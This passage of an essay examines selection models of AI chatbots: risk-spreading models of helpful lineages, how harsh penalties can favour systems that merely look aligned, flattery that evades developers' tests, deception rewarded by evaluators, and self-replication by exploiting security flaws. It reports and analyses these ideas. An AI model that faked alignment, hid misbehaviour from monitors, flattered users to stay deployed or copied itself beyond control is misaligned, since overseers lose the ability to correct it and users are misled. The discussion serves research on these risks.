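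The example assumes how strongly each trait affects people's behaviour, which is the most important question. No published study has measured this for real subscribers. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single session, and people may respond more strongly to poor advice once they have lived with its results.

### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao, who work on financial engineering at MIT, give a different reason why helping people might benefit AI systems. Their model, in a draft dated 18 November 2026, is based on spreading risk. A family of AI systems that share weights and data centres can be lost all at once, just as an investor can lose everything by putting it into one company.

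The model's basic unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference AI model. A lineage is a group of instances with the same inherited policy, such as a family of AI models. In each cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, an instance earns resources such as revenue. It is self-directed if it puts all of them into making more instances, and aligned if it spends a fraction k on a service to people. These terms describe behaviour and its cost, not motives.

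In most cycles nothing goes wrong, and a self-directed instance leaves m successors while an aligned one leaves fewer. With probability p, a shock hits the whole lineage at once, such as a failure of its shared infrastructure or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then survive only if people or the lineage itself restore them. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The targeting accuracy s is 1 if people support only the systems that benefited them and 0.5 if they support systems at random. An instance that people restore gets H successors, and A is the number the lineage can restore without human help.

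| | Successors in a normal cycle | Successors after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | m(1 − k) | sH + A |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s)H + A |

Because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth. If a share f of a lineage's instances are aligned, that average is

G(f) = p log[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fk)]

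The first part covers shocks and rises with f, while the second covers normal cycles and falls with f. If shocks occur in 2% of cycles, helping uses 10% of resources, targeting accuracy is 95%, m is 1.5, H is 1 and A is 0, then in the long run a fully self-directed lineage grows by about 40% per cycle and a fully aligned one by 34%. A lineage with about 15% aligned instances grows by 42% and eventually outnumbers both.

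Lo and Zhao derive the best share of aligned instances exactly. Writing q for A / H, the lineage's ability to restore itself relative to people's ability to restore it, their result is

f* = p / k − (1 − p)(1 − s) / (2s − 1) − (1 − p)q / (2s − 1)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance, which grows when shocks are frequent and helping is cheap. The second subtracts the restoration that people give by mistake to self-directed instances, and the third subtracts what the lineage can restore by itself. The table applies the formula to the same shock rate and cost as in the example.

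| Targeting accuracy | No self-restoration (q = 0) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% aligned | 10% | under 1% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Setting f* to zero gives two thresholds. Selection favours some helping only if targeting accuracy is above a minimum:

s_min = [(1 − p)k(1 + q) + p] / [(1 − p)k + 2p]

In the example with no self-restoration, s_min is 0.855. People would have to direct their support correctly more than 85% of the time before it favoured any helping at all. For a given targeting accuracy, there is also a maximum ability to self-restore:

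q_max = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)k] − (1 − s)

Even with perfect targeting, q_max is about 0.20, so helping people no longer gives a lineage an advantage once it can restore itself about a fifth as well as they can.

If targeting is random, f* is always zero, which is the model's main answer to Butler. A helpful lineage may make people richer and better able to support AI, but the added support benefits every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. The helpful lineage bears the whole burden of helping and gains no advantage over its rivals.

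Rewards in normal times can change this. Suppose people also give the systems they support extra resources equal to a fraction B of normal earnings. If (2s − 1)B is at least k, selection favours full alignment, even if shocks are very rare. With 95% accuracy and a 10% cost, a reward of about 11% is enough. This seems closer to how people support chatbots today, since customers pay every month and shocks that wipe out a lineage are rare. But people still have to target the reward accurately at systems that helped.

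### When dependence weakens

Selection can also remove the conditions that favoured helping. A lineage that can put resources into its own recovery will do so once each unit restores more that way than by helping people. In the model, the favoured share of aligned instances then drops abruptly to zero. If people can restore only a fixed amount in total, growth in the number of AI systems has a similar effect, because each instance receives less.

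If AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, their dependence on people still gives people some protection, even when it favours little helping. If AI activity reduced the human population, people would restore less, and the next shock would cut the AI population back. So under the model's assumptions, the AI systems cannot drive the number of people to zero. Because the harm limits itself, this result is the closest to the trade-off that Anderson and May described.

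If AI systems can recover alone, selection may favour some helping, but less than people need to survive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of plausible-looking parameters, assuming the systems could not recover alone, and found that selection favoured enough helping for people to survive in 2.4% of them. Rewards of 20% raised this to 36.4%, and more generous ranges for four of the parameters raised it to 99.7%. Lo and Zhao stress that these figures reflect the ranges they picked and are not probabilities of real outcomes.

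### Who pays for careful targeting

Directing support accurately takes work. A user who checks a chatbot's advice, reports its errors and cancels a flattering subscription gives up time and perhaps some pleasure, but everyone who uses the improved model benefits. Lo and Zhao show that if careful and careless people benefit equally, selection among people eliminates the careful ones, and the helping that depended on them disappears too.

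Careful people can do better only if part of the benefit reaches them alone and is worth more than the effort. That private benefit is zero until enough people are careful. In the example above, even if careful people never made mistakes and everyone else gave support at random, about 71% of people would have to be careful before selection favoured any helping, and one more careful person below that level would have no effect.

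The model treats carefulness as an inherited type that spreads over human generations, but real users can change their habits in a week. The free-rider problem still doesn't depend on inheritance, because an individual subscriber has little reason to audit a chatbot on behalf of millions of others.

Institutions can do some of this work, but they also make mistakes. Lo and Zhao combine errors in judging systems with failures to act on those judgements. If an institution misjudges 10% of systems and acts on its judgement 95% of the time, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. That is just above the minimum of 0.855, and selection would favour a lineage in which about 1% of instances help people.

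### Why harsh penalties can favour appearances

People can also restrict systems that behave badly by limiting their deployment or cutting off computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI system under such penalties, leaving out shocks and rewards. Self-directed systems are penalised whenever evaluators catch them. Compliant systems lose something by helping, and evaluators sometimes penalise them by mistake. The other two types go on behaving selfishly, but one incurs a loss by looking aligned and the other by spreading where evaluators have no control.

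In the paper's example, helping reduces growth by 10%, looking aligned by 15%, and escaping control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. The table shows growth relative to a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
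| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance is the best option only if the penalty lies between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, selfish behaviour is still worthwhile. Above it, mistaken penalties do so much harm that a compliant system does worse than one that only looks aligned. The range narrows as evaluators make more mistakes, and if they misjudge more than about 27% of systems, no penalty makes compliance the best option.

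The example also assumes that looking helpful takes more effort than being helpful. If it takes less, the range disappears even with fairly accurate evaluators. This is a serious worry for flattery, since telling someone his plan is good usually takes less work than improving it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which manipulated only susceptible users, matched the original model on standard tests, so it looked fine without any extra effort. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour.

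Control may have to continue even after it has worked. Suppose that restrictions have produced a fully aligned lineage, and that helping people reduces its copying by 5% per cycle compared with a self-directed rival. If people then lift the restrictions and choose at random which systems to support, the lineage's size relative to that rival falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 cycles, roughly one human generation.

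### What the model leaves out

The model's least realistic assumption for chatbots is that targeting accuracy is never below 0.5, which means that people at worst support systems at random. In the example of the honest chatbot and the flatterer, people supported the less useful one slightly more often: 63% returned to the flatterer and 60% to the honest chatbot. Selection would then work against helping even if helping had no disadvantage of its own.

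GPT-4o's return in August 2025 may be a real case of this. Its removal resembled a shock, and protesters got the model restored even though OpenAI believed that GPT-5 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance less than GPT-4o did. On that measure alone, the protesters supported the worse model. Many also had practical reasons for wanting it back, so some of their support may have been well directed.

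The insurance argument also needs instances of the same lineage to behave differently from each other. Lo and Zhao examine the case in which all instances act alike in each cycle. The lineage then cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example with perfect targeting, selection favours full alignment only if the lineage can restore itself no more than about 0.6% as well as people can, and favours no helping above that level. If instances act independently, selection favours some helping until the figure reaches about 20%. Real models probably lie between these extremes, since a model can flatter one user and correct another with the same weights.

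Nobody has good figures for how often shocks occur, or even a list of events that would count as shocks. Selection in the model can also be slow. In three of Lo and Zhao's simulations, a population released from human control typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its long-run behaviour. Developers retrain their AI models many times in a single human generation, so their decisions could easily matter more than this kind of selection. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out companies' role in selection.

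### Can people's defences keep up?

Even if careful targeting is possible, the traits it has to detect may change. In 1979, Dawkins and the biologist John Krebs analysed such contests as arms races and asked which side is under more pressure. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses one dies, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. They called this the life-dinner principle.

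For chatbots, selection pressure falls mostly on the model. A version that fails to keep its users may disappear, while a user who receives undeserved praise loses a little money or judgement and may never find out. People might therefore put little effort into defending themselves even if the total harm is large. However, flattery that is obvious enough to embarrass the developer can also get a model withdrawn. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively.

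A second reason for one-sided arms races is the rare-enemy effect. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host, but many of a reed warbler's ancestors may never have met a cuckoo. Selection therefore favours deception in cuckoos more strongly than resistance in warblers.

Flattering chatbots are common enough that people have many chances to learn about them, but knowing about flattery may not protect them much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsement influenced people just as strongly when they thought an AI had written it. Distrusting all warmth and agreement would do harm, because friends offer them too.

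Manipulation aimed at a few people is a rare enemy for both the public and the developer's testers. If a model manipulates only 2% of users, a tester who recognises manipulation whenever it appears has about a 36% chance of missing it after trying 50 randomly chosen user profiles, and about a 0.2% chance after trying 300.

*Persona Parasitology* predicts that evasive variants will appear within months of any attempt to suppress spiral personas, and cites early signs from Lopez's essay, such as conversations in encoded text. Știrile ProTV reports only that newer models are more cautious about the spiral but not immune to it. This is weak evidence either way, since a variant that evaded detection would not appear in the news.

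Unlike warblers, people can change the rules of the race. A developer can correct its tests within weeks, as OpenAI did, and can also decide what counts as success. If it asked users a month later whether the advice had worked, and kept the version that did better, usefulness would carry more weight than it does in monthly return rates. The honest chatbot in the example would be kept only if that weight rose from 0.1 to just over 0.25.

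## Manipulation, breeding or product design

A developer that decides what counts as success is much like a breeder who decides which dogs will have puppies. This comparison suggests a fairly harmless reading of the fifth premise, in which flattery is common because developers choose to copy models that have it, just as floppy ears are common among spaniels because breeders chose them. Other readings attribute flattery to a company's profits or to an accident of training. Each reading calls for a different remedy, so evidence that could distinguish them would be useful.

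### Chatbots as domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But the conditions don't specify what produces the variants or what selects among them, so they cover both bacteria in a pond and cattle on a farm. Boudry and Friederich therefore use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which rates an evolving population on several scales instead of classifying it as Darwinian or not. Most computer viruses, for example, multiply at different rates but never mutate, so they are a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

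The table applies some of these scales to chatbots.

| Scale | Wild animals | Pedigree dogs | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Small random mutations | Small random mutations | Engineers' changes, often large, with effects they only partly foresee |
| Inheritance | From the parents | From the parents | From older models, shared data and rival companies' ideas |
| Accuracy of copying | High, with rare errors | High, with rare errors | Exact for a weights file, loose for a successor |
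| What success depends on | Mostly the animal's own traits | Mostly the animal's own traits | The model's traits, but also its maker's money and market position |
| What does the selecting | Predators, disease, food supply, mates | Breeders | Companies, users and independent developers |

Boudry and Friederich regard the last row as the most important. Biologists usually call a species domesticated to the extent that people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. Companies decide which chatbots to train, release and withdraw, so by this standard chatbots are thoroughly domesticated.

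Boudry and Friederich were mainly answering Hendrycks, who expects competition to make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. They point out that dog breeders have produced meek and obedient animals by killing aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and got them, so whether a domesticated animal is safe depends on what its breeders want.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers all push AI systems to be helpful, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". So he expects domestication to produce sycophancy. His disagreement with people who call sycophancy manipulation is about how to describe it, and perhaps about who is to blame.

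He and Friederich argue that people's liking for floppy ears already explains why cocker spaniels have them. They consider it gratuitous to add that spaniel genes trick breeders into copying them by producing irresistibly cute dogs. In their view, a gene's perspective is useful mainly when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting. They treat culture in the same way. Asking what helps a superstition spread is useful if people repeat it without thinking, but the same question adds little to the history of a legal code that people deliberately revise.

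### Who controlled whom?

*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes a similar distinction. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. Boudry describes one of their examples of an ecosystem, a computer simulation called Tierra in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra without anybody selecting for them.

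Müller and his colleagues also doubt that breeders are always in control. In a passage Boudry quotes, they ask "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose and cannabis for more THC, the compound that makes users high. Intelligence does not protect against this kind of influence, since the rabies virus, which has five genes and no brain, can change a dog's behavior.

Boudry answers that this is like saying that poodle genes manipulate our preference for cuteness. Poodles are fluffy because people chose them for their fluffiness. If AI will manipulate us only in this sense, he argues, the worry extends familiar ones about addiction. *PNAS*, which also published *Evolvable AI*, printed a condensed version of his essay as a letter in July 2026.

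His reply works well for poodles but less well for cannabis. A poodle's owner can see the fluff and wants it, and a lesson in genetics would not change his mind. Sugar beet growers wanted sugar and got it, and any harm fell on people who ate too much. But a cannabis user who becomes dependent on a strong variety buys more because of the drug's effect on him, which leads growers to raise more of those plants. Although the growers breed deliberately, the plant's effect on the buyer's judgement still helps determine how many copies it leaves.

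A useful question is therefore whether the person whose choice leads to copying would choose the same way if he understood what the trait was doing. The poodle's owner would, but the dependent cannabis user might not. A reed warbler that could recognise a cuckoo chick would do better to stop feeding it.

The biological definition of manipulation requires selection for the effect but doesn't specify what does the selecting, so it doesn't rule out breeding. *The causes of COVID-19* cites the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is one type of natural selection. Darwin held a similar view, according to Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026). They read his comparison of artificial and natural selection as a generalisation from evidence and not just a teaching aid.

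Breeders can also select for a trait that natural selection already favored. According to Cosmos' *The co-evolution of plants and humans*, the archaeobotanist Robert Spengler argues that apple trees evolved sugary fruit because it enticed animals to carry their seeds away, long before anyone bred apples on purpose. Growers later selected for the same sweetness.

An experiment could test whether a chatbot's flattery is better explained by breeding or manipulation. Researchers would let people use a flattering chatbot for a month, then show a random half of them where, in their own conversations, it had agreed with them against the evidence. Everyone would then choose between that chatbot and a less flattering version. If 60% of the uninformed users and 57% of the informed ones chose the flattering version, people would seem to like praise as they like fluffy dogs, which favours the breeding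 reading. If only 35% of the informed users chose it, much of its appeal would have depended on users not noticing the flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated approving answers as better in quality, which suggests that some of them mistook approval for good advice, but nobody has tested whether telling them so would change their preference.

If breeding is the right model, the remedy is to change what the breeders select for. Companies could keep the version whose advice turned out best, and people who want praise could choose a setting that provides it.

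### What breeders do not notice

Müller and his colleagues also object that farmers breed animals for superficial traits, such as the colour of their fur or the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. They argue that this closes the gap in ability that lets people control them. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades and now far surpass the best players, but are no harder to control.

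Chess programs are good evidence against the claim that ability alone brings a wish to dominate. They are weaker evidence about flattery, because a chess program doesn't affect the judgement of the person choosing it, just as a cow's milk yield doesn't affect the farmer's ability to compare cows. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that flattery does affect the judgement of the person choosing a chatbot. In this respect, chatbots differ from almost everything people have bred.

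Continuing the exchange in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can evaluate a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agreed that this was probably true and carried some risk, but said that it had always been true of breeding, since people bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genetics.

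He and Friederich had earlier mentioned that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties because crossing plants had reactivated a dormant gene. Poison soon makes people ill, so growers can find out and discard the variety. But somebody who takes bad advice because his chatbot agreed with him may never trace the result back to the chatbot.

Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for selection whose results the breeder does not intend. *On the Origin of Species* (1859) discusses it after methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal, and before selection in nature. One of his examples was two flocks of Leicester sheep, whose owners had each bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected either man of mixing in other sheep, yet the flocks had come to look like different varieties. Farmers may have done something similar with wheat. University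 of Sheffield research, reported in SciTechDaily's *Ancient Farmers Accidentally Bred Aggressive "Warrior" Plants* (2026), suggests that conditions in early fields favoured plants that outgrew their neighbours.

Pilgrim and colleagues produced unconscious selection when they charged their agents for each token, since nobody had set out to breed agents that were bad at arithmetic. By the last round, descendants of the most successful founding agent made up 93% of the population on average, compared with 32% when replacement was random. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that such agents would probably do badly wherever somebody checks the answers, but that in some fields nobody can or does; advice about a quarrel with a friend is one example.

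The April 2025 update to GPT-4o also looks like unconscious selection, since OpenAI chose a version that users seemed to like and that turned out to flatter them. Boudry counts unconscious choices as part of domestication and says they shaped many medieval crops and dog breeds. This makes it easier to interpret such traits as products of breeding, but it also makes that interpretation much less reassuring, because we can no longer assume that somebody wanted the traits.

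Testing for the unwanted trait helps, but unless control is completely effective, it favours whatever can get round it, a drawback Müller and his colleagues compare to antibiotic resistance. Suppose a developer has four versions of a chatbot. One never flatters and keeps 60% of its users, one flatters obviously and keeps 63%, one flatters subtly and also keeps 63%, and one does both and keeps 66%. Without a test, the developer chooses the last. If it rejects every version that flatters obviously, it chooses the subtle flatterer, which still keeps more users than the one that never flatters. The developer would then have unintentionally selected for flattery that its test cannot detect.

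### The company as designer

Unconscious selection applies only if the company didn't want the trait, but a company may select for it knowingly. Müller and his colleagues argue that even if AI companies select for docility, platforms that use their models may select for engagement or virality. Boudry replies that such selection still serves human purposes, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes for maximum appeal and addictiveness.

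Tobacco is an apt comparison because the evidence is unusually clear. In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler found, partly from internal company documents, that cigarette manufacturers had designed their products to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction. Addicted smokers did lead the companies to make more cigarettes, but it would be odd to say that the cigarettes had manipulated smokers into manufacturing them.

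The feedback test cannot distinguish product design from manipulation, because an addictive cigarette passes it. The design makes smokers buy more, so the company manufactures more of that design. To tell the two apart, we have to find cases in which the company's interests conflict with the model's copying, and check whether the trait persists when the company does not want it.

User protests kept GPT-4o in service for about six months after its maker tried to withdraw it, which fits manipulation better than design. A second campaign failed, which suggests that users could delay the company's decision but not overrule it.

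Companion apps fit the design reading much better. If manipulative goodbyes turned out to be common among apps that profit from longer use and rare among others, as De Freitas and colleagues' small sample suggests, the business model would explain the behaviour. A closer test would compare a company's consumer app with the version of the same model that it sells to businesses. If the consumer app flattered people more because of instructions or training the company had chosen, design would be the better explanation. If flattery kept returning in new releases despite the company's attempts to remove it, selection by users would become more plausible.

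Competition does not always push companies towards harmful designs. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines advertised their safety records and investigated their accidents, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which exposed security failures, contributed to that airline's bankruptcy. But competition only discourages defects that customers notice and dislike. Passengers hear about plane crashes and agree that they are bad, whereas a user flattered by an AI usually has nothing to report and may be pleased. Aviation is therefore a poor guide to flattery unless somebody publishes comparable measurements of it.

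The design reading implies that the remedy is to hold the company responsible for the design, for example through consumer protection law, liability for harm, or a ban on particular techniques. It also raises a wider objection, that biological language may obscure who is responsible. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people design, own and operate robots and are responsible for what they do, and that describing robots as persons encourages bad decisions about who is responsible. She was criticising language that humanises robots, but the same worry applies to calling a chatbot a parasite, because a company whose product "evolved" to exploit people may sound like another victim.

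Describing the problem requires care, because a term like "copying machinery" groups users who had no idea what they were choosing with executives who saw the test results. The biological account could still be true, because explaining how a trait spreads does not settle who should have stopped it. Someone who breeds dangerous dogs is responsible for them even if he only meant to breed strong ones. The selection account may widen a company's responsibility, since it gives the company a reason to check for traits that nobody designed.

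### Does a deployed model have anything at stake?

Boudry has a more basic objection to talk of manipulation. Biologists call a moth's misleading wing pattern deceptive, even though the moth doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, because the pattern affects how many copies its genes leave. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that a deployed language model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems under pressure to survive. Drexler adds that many AI products are loose collections of models that software starts up for a single task, with no lasting individual that could have interests.

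This is a claim about how companies make decisions, so we can check it. OpenAI's live test in April 2025, Meta's private trials on a public ranking and GPT-4o's return in August 2025 count against it. In each case, a company compared or kept whole versions, and people's reactions influenced or could have influenced the choice. A model's behaviour affects its copying through a company's decision, just as a moth's wings affect its survival through a bird's decision.

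Boudry's two essays are also in tension. In the earlier one, he argues that deception seems to reduce a model's chances of propagating, because AI companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against deception in later releases. If so, a model's propagation does depend on whether it deceives people, at least when they find out. He could answer that this selection happens during development and not after deployment, but that distinction is weak for a chatbot whose developer tests new versions on the public.

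Part of his objection still holds. A single conversation has little effect on a version's future, and companies choose between versions too rarely for selection to have refined much. Drexler's point about loose collections of models also makes it harder to say which variant gained when a user returned. The version or the trait stands to gain or lose from selection, not the chatbot a person is talking to.

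The no-interests reading would be right about a company that chose its models without regard to how users felt about them. In its records, versions with higher approval would be no more likely to survive than others of equal ability, so b would be zero in the linear model. Flattery would be an ordinary defect, and the developer could correct it without worrying that users' choices would bring it back.

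Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which AI systems design their successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives. People therefore control selection but not the source of variation. If a system's allocation rises with its real ability and, separately, with how well it deceives its evaluators, selection favours both ability and deception. The proof does not assume that the systems intend anything, but it does assume that copying rates have an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Harris shows that without such assumptions, average copying rates need not rise.

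In this model, deception can help a less able design win. Suppose one design scores 8 for ability and 0 for deception, while another scores 6 and 3. If evaluators respond to the total, the second design wins by 9 to 8. If an objective test measures only ability, the first wins by 8 to 6. Harris therefore suggests that people should allocate resources by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by their own judgement. This would stop rewarding deception but would not remove it, because a design that scored 8 and 3 would tie with the honest one on the objective test.

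The suggestion works better for some uses than others. A developer can check objectively whether a program runs or a calculation is correct, but not whether someone should forgive his brother. People are most exposed to flattery in conversations about such personal questions, where a company has little except their reactions to judge the answers by.

### By-products and plans

Even where users' reactions influence copying, chatbots' flattery may have begun as a by-product of the human writing and ratings they learn from. Boudry explains apparent deception in a similar way. Models learn to continue text, so a model given a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will write declarations of love when given a romance. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to leave may be continuing a kind of scene found in many novels.

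That would explain how the trait began but not why it persists. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" in 1982 for a feature that evolved for one reason, or for none, and later proved useful for another. Feathers, for instance, appeared in dinosaurs that could not fly. Flattery could likewise enter a model from its training text and then survive several rounds of releases because users prefer it. The fifth premise would then be false about how flattery began but true about why it persists.

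To test the by-product reading, researchers could compare commercial chatbots with university models trained on similar text and ratings but never tested on the public or kept for their popularity. If both kinds flattered people equally, selection among released versions would have added nothing. Researchers could also follow a model after its developer had corrected the training. If flattery is a by-product, it should not reappear once its cause is gone, even if the developer keeps choosing versions by how many users return.

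The remedy would be to fix the training, for instance by asking raters to check whether an answer is true before they say whether they like it. This is the easiest of the remedies because the developer would not have to go against its own customers' wishes. But it would fail if the company then chose among the corrected versions by popularity and happened to keep the most flattering one.

A sufficiently capable model might also work out that pleasing people would help keep it in service, and please them for that reason. This would be planning rather than an evolved trait, and the model's behaviour would change with the information it had about its own replacement. The remedy would be to test for such changes and to give the model no say in its own deployment.

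### If nobody is the breeder

All these readings except the last assume that some person or company makes the copying decisions. Müller and his colleagues object that this is no longer quite true of models with public weights, which anyone can copy and modify cheaply. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, and Müller's group thinks this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still not blind. Most crops and dog breeds came from countless separate decisions, and he expects varied tastes to produce varied AI systems, as they produced varied dogs.

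Dog breeders have produced many sizes, shapes and coats, but nearly all breeds tolerate people because nearly all owners wanted that. Similarly, if most people enjoy approval, thousands of independent developers could produce very different chatbots that all tend to flatter.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose judging how close a system is to an ecosystem by five conditions: whether it can start new copies of itself; whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist; whether something produces variation; whether rewards, engagement or market performance select among the variants; and whether it can act on the outside world. Today's chatbots meet most of these conditions to some degree. The main exception is the first, because people or their software still start the copies.

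Flattery could matter less for copying as AI models become more independent. Müller and his colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite experiments in which language models copied themselves without explicit prompting, and one in which models did so by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They also argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate. A model that could copy itself onto any vulnerable computer would not need anyone to like it, although flattery might still help it get access in the first place.

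The proposed remedies differ in strictness. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, he and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, but distrusts the principle because it tends to ignore the benefits lost by avoiding a technology. One of his examples is nuclear power, which he says could have prevented many deaths from air pollution.

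Absolute control of copying would be an extreme response to a problem as specific as flattery. It might not work either, since a central authority that chose models by their popularity would also select for flattery. Rana and Singh propose, more modestly, that developers of high-impact AI agents keep lineage records of their system prompts, fine-tuned add-ons, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. If the records also included how users reacted to each version and why the developer kept or rejected it, researchers could check whether flattery was present before anyone selected for it, whether the developer wanted it, and whether it kept coming back after the developer tried to remove it.
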